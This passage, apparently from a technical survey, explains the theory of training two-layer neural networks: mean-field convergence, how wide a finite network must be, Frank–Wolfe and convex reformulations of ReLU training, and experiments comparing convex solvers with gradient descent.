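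The convergence assumption can be weakened. For sigmoid-type units, it is enough that the signed weight density μ converges, even if the joint distribution keeps changing, because μ determines the network's function. For ReLU-type units, it is enough that the distribution of directions converges, with each unit weighted by its squared size.

If a network can classify every training example correctly, the distribution of units cannot converge under the logistic loss without a penalty. By the theorem, any limit of the distribution would minimise the loss, but this loss has no minimum, because scaling up the outputs of such a network always lowers it. Wojtowytsch's theorem also excludes this case, because it requires the expected loss at each input to grow without limit as the output goes to plus or minus infinity.

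Petit and colleagues (2026) mention a more recent abstract principle that gives conditions under which a Wasserstein gradient flow approaches the set of stationary distributions. Researchers have not yet applied it to neural networks. Even if they did, a flow could approach the set without converging to any single distribution in it.

### Which premises have gone

Petit and colleagues drop several assumptions for training without a penalty. They allow Gaussian starting weights and no longer need exact homogeneity. GELU and SiLU units resemble ReLU units only when their input weights are large, so they track units whose |u| and ‖θ‖ are both large and stay within a fixed ratio range. These units grow exponentially, as in the ReLU case. The argument requires the inputs to have a density, so it doesn't cover a finite training set.

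Their alternative argument does allow finite data and networks with several outputs, but it assumes that for every non-optimal distribution, a(θ)² has a local maximum that curves downwards in every direction. A unit near this maximum whose output weight has the opposite sign to a(θ) moves towards the maximum while its output weight grows, which again contradicts convergence. With several outputs, a(θ) is a vector, and the proof must also control the direction of the output weights.

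The paper also corrects the 2018 proof for sigmoid-type units. Chizat and Bach assumed that the slope of a(θ) along the edge of the growth region is bounded away from zero, even when that region extends to infinity. This fails because the slope of a bounded feature tends to zero as θ grows. Petit and colleagues instead bound the slope multiplied by ‖θ‖ away from zero, which requires an extra assumption on how this product changes near the limit. They verify this assumption for inputs with a continuous, rapidly decaying density.

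In exchange, the initialisation must put units near every weight setting. This is a stronger condition than separation, though Petit and colleagues expect that a weaker one would suffice. The theorems still assume that the flow converges, and most also assume the technical condition on slopes. They don't give a convergence rate.

Convergence rates for gradient descent without noise are known in special cases, such as the narrow bumps studied by Javanmard and colleagues and the instantly adjusting output weights studied by Barboni and colleagues. Petit and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem of Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna that the training error converges exponentially for wide networks with fixed output weights. The theorem requires linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates.

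The training speed of ReLU networks without a penalty is also limited. The average squared size of the weights grows more slowly than linearly in training time t, and a network with small weights cannot approximate every Lipschitz function of many inputs well. Wojtowytsch cites a result that, for general targets, the expected squared error cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)) when the data fill d dimensions. With d = 100, halving the error at that rate multiplies the training time by about 24 million.

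## How wide must a finite network be?

The infinite-width theorems describe a finite network only as long as its m units behave like independent draws from the evolving distribution of units. The units start as independent draws, but training makes them depend on one another, and the resulting error can grow with training time.

### The error from sampling

By the earlier sampling formula, a network with m hidden features drawn independently from a distribution p has an expected squared sampling error of order 1/m. With squared loss, this error adds to the error of the infinite network.

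In 2018 Mei and colleagues used this to bound the error of the best network of width m. Suppose p is optimal and there is no penalty. At least one network sampled from p has an error no higher than the average over such networks. No finite network has a lower error than p, because a finite network is itself a distribution of units. The lowest error at width m is therefore within K/m of the infinite-width minimum, where K is the mean square of a unit's contribution under p.

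The constant need not grow with the input dimension. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, recall a 1993 theorem of Barron's in which the number of units needed for a given excess error depends only on the smoothness of the target and the size of the inputs. For the target cos(a·x) and inputs of length at most r, some network with m units has excess error at most (2r‖a‖)²/m. With r = 1 and ‖a‖ = 5, an excess error of 0.01 takes at most 10,000 units, whether the input has ten coordinates or a thousand. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a network.

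### How training makes units depend on one another

Each unit moves downhill on the first variation V, which depends on all the units through the network's outputs. Take one training example with target y and a feature that always equals 1, so that the output is the average of the output weights uⱼ. With squared loss and no penalty, duⱼ/dt = 2(y − f). Suppose the uⱼ start as independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ū₀ be their initial average, which is typically about 1/√m in size. Then

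uⱼ(t) = uⱼ(0) + (y − ū₀)(1 − e^(−2t)).

At infinite width the initial average is exactly 0, so the same formula holds with y in place of y − ū₀. After training, every unit of the finite network is therefore shifted by −ū₀ from its infinite-width counterpart. Because they share this shift, two units that were independent at the start have covariance −1/m at the end.

The outputs of the finite and infinite networks differ by ū₀e^(−2t), which tends to zero because the dependence between the units lets them jointly correct the sampling error.

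Probabilists call independence between particles "chaos", and say that chaos propagates if the particles stay nearly independent as they move. The standard proof pairs each unit with an imaginary twin that starts at the same weights but moves with the velocity of the infinite network. Each twin's path depends only on its own starting point, so the m twins remain independent, and their average output differs from the infinite network's by a squared error of order 1/m. The proof then bounds the gap Δⱼ between unit j and its twin.

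### Why the simplest bound grows exponentially

A unit and its twin separate for two reasons. The sampling error gives them slightly different velocities, by an amount of order 1/√m, and any existing gap between them changes their velocities further. If velocities change by at most L per unit of distance, the typical gap obeys

d‖Δ‖/dt ≤ L‖Δ‖ + c/√m, and hence ‖Δ‖ ≤ (c/(L√m))(e^(Lt) − 1).

The second step is Grönwall's inequality. Mei and colleagues' 2018 theorem has this form. For bounded, smooth units with D weights each, the errors of the finite and infinite networks differ up to training time T by at most

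C e^(CT) √(D/m),

up to logarithms, with high probability. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with or without noise. The step size has to shrink along with 1/m.

The exponential growth does sometimes occur. In the tanh example, gaps between units near the saddle at (0, 0) grow like e^(1.52t) while the output is close to 0. If a gap starts at 1/√m, keeping it below 0.1 requires about 2,100 units up to t = 1, 930,000 up to t = 3 and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ up to t = 10. Units normally leave the saddle well before t = 10, but a bound built from the largest growth rate applies that rate the whole time. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve the exponential in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics.

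For noisy training, combining this bound with the convergence theorem gives a required width of at least C₀e^(C₀T)D, where D is the number of weights per unit and T is the training time the infinite network needs. Since T can be exponential in D, the required width can be doubly exponential in D. For example, if D = 10, T = e¹⁰ and C₀ = 1, the required width exceeds 10^9,000.

The same theorem requires only a modest width when T is small. Mei and colleagues return to separating two classes of Gaussian inputs, this time with a monotone activation, and prove that T does not grow with the input dimension d once d is large enough. A width and a number of examples proportional to d are therefore enough. In their experiment with 800 units and 40 input coordinates, the lengths of the weight vectors closely followed the predicted distribution.

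The 2019 paper gives a bound on the required width that does not depend on the dimension. This is plausible because the average of m independent vectors of length at most K has a root-mean-square distance of at most K/√m from its mean, in any number of dimensions. The paper also covers trainable output weights that start within a fixed bound, although with noise the required width in that case still depends on the dimension. These bounds hold only for a bounded training time. Mei and colleagues remark that the global convergence theorems in general still give no useful bound on the width.

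### Noise and a bound for all times

With noise, a finite network converges to an equilibrium that does not depend on its starting point, so early errors do not accumulate forever. Because the objective is convex, this equilibrium is close to the infinite-width optimum p*.

Let P be the joint distribution of all m units and p₁ the distribution of any one of them. Noisy training of the finite network decreases

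E_P[loss + weight decay] + (λ₃/m) ∫ P ln P,

where E_P is the average over random networks drawn from P. Two inequalities bound this quantity from below. The average loss over random networks is at least the loss of their average output, because the loss is convex. Also, ∫P ln P is at least m∫p₁ ln p₁, with equality when the units are independent. The quantity is therefore never below Q(p₁), the infinite-width objective at p₁.

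If the units are independent draws from p*, the quantity equals Q(p*) + C/m, where for squared loss C is the variance of one unit's contribution averaged over the data. The equilibrium minimises the quantity, so at equilibrium

Q(p₁) − Q(p*) ≤ C/m and KL(p₁‖p*) ≤ C/(λ₃m),

where the second inequality follows from Chizat's entropy sandwich. Neither bound contains the training time or a log-Sobolev constant.

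The speed of convergence does depend on a log-Sobolev constant, and a crude estimate of that constant shrinks exponentially as the network widens. With m hidden units, the equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−m(loss + weight decay)/λ₃). For logistic loss and contributions between −½ and ½, the loss varies by at most ½, so applying the Holley–Stroock bound to all the units together gives a factor of e^(−m/(2λ₃)). For 1,000 units and λ₃ = 1, this factor is e^(−500).

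The estimate is much better for one unit at a time. Moving one unit while the others stay fixed changes the output by at most 1/m, so m times the loss changes by at most 1. The factor is then e^(−1/λ₃), the same as at infinite width. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) builds on this kind of one-unit estimate to prove that the finite network stays close to the infinite one at all times when the objective is convex in the distribution.

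Glasgow and Bruna (2026) point out in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* that, for training with noise, the log-Sobolev assumption often only moves the exponential dependence from the width to the running time.

The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues, which does not use the infinite-width limit, requires a width of order n². For the 60,000 images of MNIST, that is about 3.6 billion units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

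### The sharp rate for a few units

We can also measure propagation of chaos by comparing the joint distribution of k of the m units with that of k independent draws from the infinite-width distribution. The older coupling argument gives a squared Wasserstein distance of order k/m. Arnese and Lacker prove that both this distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are of order k²/m², and a known Gaussian example shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. For one unit in a network of 1,000, that means roughly 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, ignoring constants.

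The example with a constant feature shows where the square comes from. Its units end with pairwise correlations of about −1/m, and two Gaussian variables with a small correlation r have a divergence of about r²/2 from independent ones.

Up to a fixed time, the theorem requires non-zero noise, a sub-Gaussian starting distribution (with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's) and velocities with six bounded derivatives. The constants grow exponentially with time. A bound for all times needs two more conditions:

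- The dynamics must be strongly displacement monotone. In a gradient flow, this means that the objective is strongly displacement convex, with some constant κ > 0.
- The units must interact weakly. The sensitivity of a unit's velocity to the positions of the others must stay below κ/√3, or about 0.58κ.

Arnese and Lacker doubt that the second condition is necessary, but nobody has shown how to remove it in general.

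Neural networks seldom satisfy the first condition. The tanh example can satisfy it only if λ₁λ₂ is at least 2.32, and the best network without noise then outputs zero. The requirement of bounded derivatives also excludes a tanh unit with a trainable output weight, because its curvature grows with |u|.

A sharper rate for a few units would not reduce the width a network needs either. Even if the units were perfectly independent, the network's output, which averages all m of them, would have a squared error of order 1/m.

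### Without noise: fast convergence in place of noise

Glasgow and Bruna obtain a bound for all times without noise, by assuming that the infinite network's error falls fast enough. They study squared loss with no penalty, smooth activations and fixed, equal output weights, so that only the input weights train. To leading order, the gap between unit j and its twin obeys

dΔⱼ/dt = DⱼΔⱼ − (1/m) Σₖ HⱼₖΔₖ + (a source of order 1/√m).

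The matrix Dⱼ describes how the unit's own velocity changes with its position. Gaps widen where V curves downwards. The matrices Hⱼₖ describe the influence of the other units, and their combined effect can only shrink the gaps. In the constant-feature example, D is zero and the H term corrects the output.

Grönwall's inequality, applied directly, replaces D with a constant growth rate. But D is an average over the data of the network's error on each example times the second derivative of a feature. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most C√ℒ, where ℒ is the infinite network's mean squared error above the lowest possible value. The amplification therefore dies out as the infinite network learns. Over all time, the total amplification is at most

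exp(C ∫ √ℒ dt).

If ℒ falls like t^(−c), the integral is finite exactly when c > 2. This is the main assumption of the theorem.

The source term remains, and it can push a unit steadily away from its twin, so that after time t the gap is of order t/√m. The largest gaps lie in directions that barely affect the output. For example, suppose a single coordinate follows dX/dt = −hX + δ√h, starting from X = 0. X tends to δ/√h, which is large if h is small, but the squared effect on the output, hX², never exceeds δ². With δ = 0.01 and h = 10⁻⁶, the weight eventually drifts by almost 10, while the squared effect on the output stays below 0.0001. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, and expect that the weights need not stay close.

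Their estimates hold up to a time of about m^(1/6). By then ℒ is about m^(−c/6), and the finite network's error is of similar size. Gradient flow never raises the finite network's error, so from then on both networks stay close to the target and hence to each other. For all times, up to logarithms, the mean squared difference between their outputs is at most

(a polynomial in d) × m^(−min(1, c/6)).

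If ℒ falls like t⁻³, halving this bound takes four times as many units. If ℒ falls like t⁻⁶ or faster, halving the bound takes twice as many, as with independent draws. The proof also covers finite step sizes and finite training sets. Reaching an error ε then takes a number of units, examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The constants are too large to be useful for choosing the width of a real network. The explicit version for continuous training on the full data distribution multiplies d/m by exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))), where C is at least 1 and B, also at least 1, is the time before the error starts to fall. Even with C = B = 1 and c = 6, this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If B is proportional to ln d, the factor grows as a power of d.

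The assumption on ℒ is also strong. It implies that the units converge to a limit, which Chizat and Bach had to assume, and that this limit represents the target exactly. For ReLU networks and general targets in d dimensions, Wojtowytsch's earlier bound on training speed rules out decay faster than t^(−4/(d−2)). That exponent exceeds 2 only when d is below 4, so in higher dimensions the assumption can hold only for special targets. A similar restriction probably applies to smooth activations. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because fitting two-layer networks is computationally hard in the worst case.

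Glasgow and Bruna measured the decay on several synthetic problems and found that it was often fast enough when the target was an average over a smooth distribution of units. Their proof does not cover ordinary ReLU units, whose gradients are unstable near θ = 0. They believe the theorem extends to trainable output weights but have not checked every detail.

A 2020 theorem gives a similar result without noise when the error falls like t⁻⁴. It takes the width to infinity before the training time, so it gives no guarantee for a network of fixed width.

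### How many units small experiments needed

Experiments on small problems succeed with far fewer units than any of these bounds require. Chizat and Bach trained networks to reproduce targets with a known number of units. They also tested sparse deconvolution, the recovery of a few spikes on a circle from a blurred and noisy signal. Each spike's position and weight play the roles of a unit's input and output weights.

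| Target | Starting weights | Failed with | Succeeded with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network of 4 units | On a small sphere around the origin | 5 units | 10 and 100 |
| 5 spikes | Evenly spaced positions, weight 0 | 6 particles | 10 and 100 |
| 5 spikes | Evenly spaced positions, weight 1 | 15 particles | 30 |
| 5 spikes | Evenly spaced positions, weights 1 and −1 | none reported | 10 |

The third row shows that the initialisation matters as much as the number of particles. Chizat and Bach explain that, to escape the local minimum, some particle has to acquire a negative weight at the right position. A particle that starts with weight 1 can do this only by sliding along a narrow ridge of V, so the particles must be dense enough for one to lie near the ridge. Starting the particles at weight 0, or with weights of both signs, avoids the problem. In the setting of the second row, they found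 that more than 7 particles were always enough.

A simple calculation suggests why a few extra units can help so much. In the earlier ReLU problem with inputs 1 and −1, training fits both examples if and only if at least one unit starts with θ > 0 and at least one with θ < 0. If the signs are random, training fails with probability 2^(1−m), which is 1/16 for five units and 1/512 for ten. More generally, if a share s of the starting distribution leads out of a bad region, the probability that none of the m units starts in that share is (1 − s)^m, which falls to 1 per cent at about 4.6/s units. This calculation does not rule out s being exponentially small when the inputs have many coordinates.

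An experiment by Fang and colleagues fits the same pattern. Wide networks learned a target made of four sigmoid units, but a four-unit network did not. In the wide networks, the trained input weights lay along the directions of the four target units' weights instead of at those four points, probably because the inputs had a standard deviation of 100. Such large inputs make a sigmoid unit almost a step function, so the length of θ hardly matters. Even with noise during training, some idle units remained stuck where the equilibrium density is low.

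In further experiments, Chizat and Bach used inputs of dimension 100 and targets with 20 ReLU or sigmoid units. Gradient descent on both layers needed only slightly more than 20 units to reach the lowest error, up to optimisation error. These results suggest that the required width can depend on the target's complexity rather than the input dimension, but no theorem proves this. The targets were also favourable because each came from a small network of the same type as the trained network.

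Training only the output weights is a convex problem, but the fixed features must already include good ones. To have a fixed feature within 30 degrees of every direction in 100 dimensions, a network needs more than 2⁹⁹ units, or about 6 × 10²⁹. In the experiments, training only the output weights gave much higher errors than training both layers at the same width.

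## Can the convex problem be solved directly?

Gradient descent reaches the convex optimum only indirectly, by moving units. A solver could instead optimise the signed weight density μ directly, although that problem has infinitely many unknowns. Exact methods do exist and are practical when the inputs have few dimensions, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the dimension.

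### Adding one unit at a time

The Frank–Wolfe method, also called the conditional-gradient method, minimises the average loss over all networks whose total weight ∫|μ| dθ is at most a budget δ. The budget replaces the ℓ1-type penalty that weight decay produces. Bach describes the method for networks of unlimited width. Step t has three parts:

1. Compute the loss derivative at each training example under the current network f.
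2. Find the θ at which |a(θ)| is largest, where a(θ) is the average over the data of the loss derivative times the feature. Give the new unit the output weight u = −δ if a(θ) is positive and u = δ if it is negative. No unit within the budget has a lower first variation.
3. Mix the new unit into the network: f ← (1 − ρ)f + ρ u h(θ, ·), with ρ = 2/(t + 1).

In the "fully corrective" version, the solver instead refits the output weights of all the units found so far. This refitting is a convex problem with one unknown per unit.

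The third part moves along the mixture path. In the two-example problem where a tanh unit is stuck at θ ≈ 1.47, Frank–Wolfe therefore adds a unit at a clearly negative θ, where the first variation is lowest, without crossing the barrier in between.

For squared loss and features with mean square at most B², the loss after t steps exceeds the lowest value within the budget by at most

16B²δ²/(t + 1).

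Bach prints a constant of 4 instead of 16. The general theorem uses the largest distance between two functions within the budget, which is 2Bδ, while the printed constant corresponds to Bδ. With B = 1 and δ = 4, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 25,600 steps and as many units, whatever the input dimension. The method also provides an upper bound on the remaining gap as it runs. Because the loss is convex, the gap is at most the average over the data of the loss derivative times the difference between f and the new unit's output.

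### Finding the best unit is NP-hard

All of this assumes that we can find the best unit, which is a non-convex search over θ. Bach explains why the search is hard for threshold units, which output 1 if θ·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the loss derivatives are +1 and half are −1. A threshold unit then classifies the examples into these two groups, and if it misclassifies a fraction e of them, |a(θ)| is |½ − e|. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard to distinguish datasets on which some hyperplane makes almost no errors from datasets on which every hyperplane is wrong almost half the time. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. So it is NP-hard even to find a unit within a constant factor of the best one. Bach extends the result to ReLU units by a reduction.

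Maximising |a(θ)| to within a constant factor would have been enough. If the search always finds a unit whose |a(θ)| is at least 1/κ of the maximum, a modified Frank–Wolfe method reaches a loss no higher than the minimum for the smaller budget δ/κ.

The search is easy for some datasets. Suppose the training inputs are orthonormal, which requires n ≤ d. Any vector of n outputs then comes from a linear unit whose weight vector has the same norm as the outputs. A ReLU replaces negative outputs with zeros, which cannot increase their norm, so a linear unit with no greater weight norm gives the same outputs. The solver can therefore restrict the search to θ with θ·xᵢ ≥ 0 for every example, where the ReLU has no effect and the problem is convex. d'Aspremont and Pilanci (2020), in *Global Convergence of Frank Wolfe on One Hidden Layer Networks*, use this property, called "spike-free", to make every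 step tractable. The property fails when n > d. In that case, they suggest using a small random subset of the examples at each step, which limits the method's guaranteed accuracy.

Chizat and Bach note that people usually replace the exact search with an approximate one. The method works better in practice if the solver also adjusts the input weights of the units it has already added, which makes it resemble ordinary training.

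### Grids and moments

A fixed grid of features avoids the search but is practical only in low dimensions. The moment hierarchy, which Chizat and Bach also review, represents μ by its moments, the integrals of products of powers of the coordinates of θ. If the features are polynomials in θ, the loss depends on finitely many moments. A list of numbers must satisfy certain conditions to be the moments of a distribution, and a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programmes (convex problems over positive semidefinite matrices) enforces these conditions increasingly closely.

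For 100 input weights there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four, and the number rises steeply with the degree. Chizat and Bach say that the computation required grows exponentially with dimension. In two or more dimensions, the method is guaranteed to converge to the optimum only as the size of the programmes tends to infinity. Tanh and ReLU features are not polynomials, so the method does not apply to them directly.

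### A finite programme for ReLU networks

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen found an exact finite form of the convex problem for ReLU networks with weight decay on both layers. The activation pattern of a ReLU unit is the list of training examples on which θ·x ≥ 0. The infinitely many possible θ produce only finitely many patterns, which can be numbered from 1 to P. Let dᵢₖ be 1 if pattern i includes example k and 0 otherwise.

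The weight vectors θ with pattern i form a cone Kᵢ, in which θ·xₖ ≥ 0 if dᵢₖ = 1 and θ·xₖ ≤ 0 if dᵢₖ = 0. Inside the cone, the unit's output on example k is dᵢₖ θ·xₖ, which is linear in θ.

Suppose several units have pattern i and positive output weights. Replace them with the single vector

v = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼθⱼ,

summed over those units. This vector is still in Kᵢ, because a cone of this kind contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The training outputs stay the same, since dᵢₖ v·xₖ is the total contribution of the merged units. The penalty cannot rise. Weight decay amounts to √(λ₁λ₂)(1/m) Σⱼ |uⱼ|‖θⱼ‖, and by the triangle inequality this is at least √(λ₁λ₂)‖v‖. One vector vᵢ per pattern is therefore enough for the positive output weights, and one vector wᵢ for the negative ones. The training problem becomes

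minimise (1/n) Σₖ L(Σᵢ dᵢₖ xₖ·(vᵢ − wᵢ), yₖ) + √(λ₁λ₂) Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

with vᵢ and wᵢ in Kᵢ for every i.

The loss is convex in the unknowns, the penalty is convex and the constraints are linear. The penalty sums the vectors' lengths without squaring them, so it sets whole vectors to zero and keeps only some patterns. This penalty is called a group lasso.

Each non-zero vector v in the solution gives one unit of the network. When λ₁ = λ₂, that unit has θ = v√(m/‖v‖) and u = √(m‖v‖), or u = −√(m‖v‖) if v is one of the wᵢ. The network needs at least as many units as there are non-zero vectors, and by the earlier bound n + 1 units are always enough. Pilanci and Ergen prove the equivalence with the convex programme by duality, and Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) prove it without duality in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*.

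The merging argument depends on the regulariser. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) penalises how fast the network's output can change with its input and allows several units to share a pattern.

### Three points on a line

If the inputs lie on a line and the units have no bias, only the sign of θ matters, so there are two patterns regardless of the number of examples. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) shows that the programme then has a single solution, and uses it to study how the optimal networks are connected.

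With a bias, each input x becomes the pair (x, 1), and three points have six activation patterns. A unit can be active on none of the points, all of them, only the left, only the right, the left and middle, or the middle and right. The programme has a vector of two numbers for each pattern and sign, which makes 24 unknowns.

Take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. This is the dataset on which Boursier and Flammarion showed that gradient descent from tiny weights ends at the constant 0.7. With squared loss and √(λ₁λ₂) = 0.01, three vectors are non-zero at the optimum. Written as (slope, bias), they are (0.961, 0), (−0.961, 0) and (0, 0.118), all with positive output weights. The network computes

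f(x) = 0.961|x| + 0.118.

The targets minus the outputs are 0.0167, −0.0183 and 0.0167. Adding a small amount of a unit with slope 1 and bias 0 lowers the loss at a rate of (2/3)(0.0167 × 0.9) = 0.01, the same rate at which the penalty rises. The unit with slope −1 gives the same figure by symmetry, and the constant unit gives (2/3)(0.0167 − 0.0183 + 0.0167) = 0.01. Every other unit of length 1 lowers the loss more slowly, so no change lowers the objective. The objective is 0.021, compared with 0.187 for the constant 0.7.

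As the decay tends to zero, the solution tends to |x| + 0.1, and its vectors have a total length of 2.1. Two units are enough to fit the data exactly, but their vectors then have a total length of at least 2.113.

### How many patterns there are

Each example defines a hyperplane θ·xₖ = 0 through the origin of weight space, and the patterns correspond to the regions between the hyperplanes. If the inputs have rank r (they span r dimensions), the number of patterns satisfies

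P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, with k running from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The first bound is exact for inputs in general position. For 300 examples it gives:

| Rank r | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 89,702 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 300 | 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Pilanci and Ergen give the solution time as order d³r³(n/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in n for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank.

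Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs. This does not contradict the polynomial result, because their problem prescribes the number of hidden units, which may be too small to reach the optimum of the convex programme. Extra width removes this difficulty. For a single ReLU, *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows that, under a standard assumption, the training time must grow like n raised to a power proportional to d.

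Researchers have found other special cases. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for networks in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed width w, its running time is polynomial in the number of examples, but the exponent grows with w2^w. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses the fact that units with few non-zero weights have far fewer patterns. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs there can be about 10¹³⁹ patterns, but there are at most 9.9 million if each unit has non-zero weights on only two inputs.

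### Approximations with guarantees

Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random weight vectors, keeping only the patterns they produce, and solving the smaller programme. Mishkin and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimum unchanged if the sample contains every pattern that an optimal network uses and the network is wide enough. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses a sampled programme to learn from people's preferences, and cites this work to say that the optimum is unchanged under mild conditions. With 10¹⁷ patterns the condition on the sample is not mild, because a small random sample may miss patterns that an optimal network uses.

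*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) bounds how much sampling the activation patterns can raise the optimal objective value, assuming Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. If the number of sampled patterns is at least a certain multiple of the larger of ln n and the number of units in the optimal network, where n is the number of examples, then with high probability the optimal value of the sampled problem is at most C√(ln 2n) times the true optimum. For n = 1,000 the square root is about 2.8, but C is an unspecified constant. In the paper's experiment with 300 examples and ten inputs, about 30 units were enough to optimise the objective well.

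They also prove that gradient methods end within the same factor of the optimum if fewer than half of the initial patterns change during training and the changes are random. Gradient descent satisfied this in their tests on random data and MNIST. But units whose patterns rarely change have not moved far, so the assumption best fits training close to the kernel regime.

Mishkin and colleagues simplify the programme by dropping the cone constraints. This gives a "gated" ReLU network, in which a fixed vector decides when each unit is active and a separate trainable vector determines its output. Training this network is a group lasso problem, which is much easier to solve. To return to a ReLU network, they write each trained vector as a difference of two vectors in the cone, which leaves the training outputs unchanged and can only increase the penalty. If the inputs are linearly independent,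 the penalty at most doubles. With many more examples than dimensions, the cones are narrow and no constant factor bounds the increase.

*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) avoids patterns. Its programme has one unknown matrix, which collects the products of the units' weights and their positive and negative parts on the data. With d inputs, c outputs and n training examples, the matrix is square with d + c + 2n rows, whatever the width, so for the 60,000 images of MNIST it would have about 15 billion entries. The programme is exact and convex, but still NP-hard, because one constraint requires part of the matrix to be a sum of products of non-negative vectors. Replacing that constraint with a weaker one gives a semidefinite programme that solvers can handle in polynomial time. A heuristic then converts the solution into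 network weights, and the resulting test accuracy was competitive with two kernel methods.

### Convex solvers against gradient descent

Pilanci and Ergen compared the convex programme with stochastic gradient descent on five points on a line, which have only ten activation patterns. They ran gradient descent ten times each at widths of 8, 15 and 50 units. At small widths the runs got stuck above the convex optimum, and more of them reached it as the width grew. On a two-dimensional problem with 50 examples and 50 units, most runs ended slightly above the optimum, and the convex programme could do better than gradient descent even with only a sample of the patterns.

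Mishkin and colleagues generated labels with a random network of 100 units. Four of ten runs of stochastic gradient descent stopped at suboptimal points, while every run of the convex solver classified all the training examples correctly. The solver had an advantage in this comparison, because it was given all the patterns that gradient descent had visited, plus 100 random ones.

Their larger test covered 438 problems, built from 73 small datasets with six strengths of weight decay. They counted a problem as solved once the objective was at most twice the lowest value any method found, so the test measures how quickly each method reaches a rough solution. The gated solver solved half of the problems about a hundred times faster than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a widely used variant of it. The solver for true ReLU networks solved 25 per cent more problems than the best alternative.

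On images, Mishkin and colleagues trained gated networks with four methods and measured these test accuracies, in per cent.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex solver | 97.6 | 56.4 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 97.2 | 54.3 |
| Adagrad | 97.5 | 54.2 |
| Adam | 98.0 | 50.1 |

The solver has an advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. On 20 of the small datasets, test accuracy was broadly similar. The solver's practical gains are more in speed and consistency between runs than in better predictions.

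### How much width gradient descent needs to find the convex optimum

A network with n + 1 units can represent the convex optimum, but gradient descent may need far more units to find it. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) divides the network's weight space into regions where every unit keeps the same activation pattern and the same sign of output weight. It proves that almost all regions contain a global minimum, and no worse local minimum, once the width is of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor.

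The proof relies on the fact that some optimal network uses at most n + 1 combinations of pattern and sign. A region is good if its units include all of these combinations. In the three-point example there are 12 combinations and the optimum uses three. If each unit's combination is random, 48 units include all three with probability above 95 per cent. With 300 examples and ten inputs, the same reasoning would require more than 10¹⁷ units.

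For orthogonal inputs, Boursier and colleagues prove that a width of this order is necessary. Without weight decay, a width of order n/d is enough for bad local minima to be rare, according to earlier work they cite. Weight decay makes the problem harder because many networks fit the data exactly but few do so with the smallest weights. Their theorem counts all regions equally, although some are much larger than others. In experiments with Gaussian starting weights, they saw similar behaviour, and smaller widths gave good results for some kinds of data.

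Small starting weights can keep training from reaching the global optimum even when the landscape is favourable. On one family of data, Boursier and colleagues show that gradient descent with weak weight decay can settle on a fit with the fewest active units instead of the smallest weights. In the three-point example, two units can fit the data, but the fit with the smallest total length needs three.

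## Does the theory describe networks trained in practice?

Most of the guarantees so far are for infinitely many smooth units that move continuously along the full gradient, often with added Gaussian noise. Practitioners train finite networks, often with ReLU units, in discrete steps on small batches and without added noise. Some of these differences matter much more than others. In a rival explanation of why wide networks reach zero training loss, the units hardly move and the distribution of features plays almost no part.

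### Dropping the idealisations

A finite width adds an error that shrinks as the network grows, though the bounds that hold for all training times need strong assumptions.

Discrete steps are easier to analyse. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) analyses noisy training of m units in steps of size η, using a reduced sample of the units in place of all of them at each step. After k steps, the objective exceeds its infinite-width minimum by at most e^(−cηk) times the starting excess, plus two errors, where c is a log-Sobolev constant. The first error is of order (ln m)³/(cm) and comes from the finite width and the reduced sample. The second comes from the discrete steps and, for small η, is of order ηλ₃D/c, where D is the number of weights per unit. When the noise is weak, c can be exponentially small, and η must then be exponentially small too. Tsipory and colleagues point out that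 practitioners usually take larger steps than the infinite-width analyses allow, and cite evidence that larger steps improve predictions.

The smoothness assumption is harder to drop. For ReLU units, Wojtowytsch's theorem requires a smooth distribution of inputs, and Boursier and Flammarion's three-example dataset shows that training on finite data can fail to reach the global optimum at any width.

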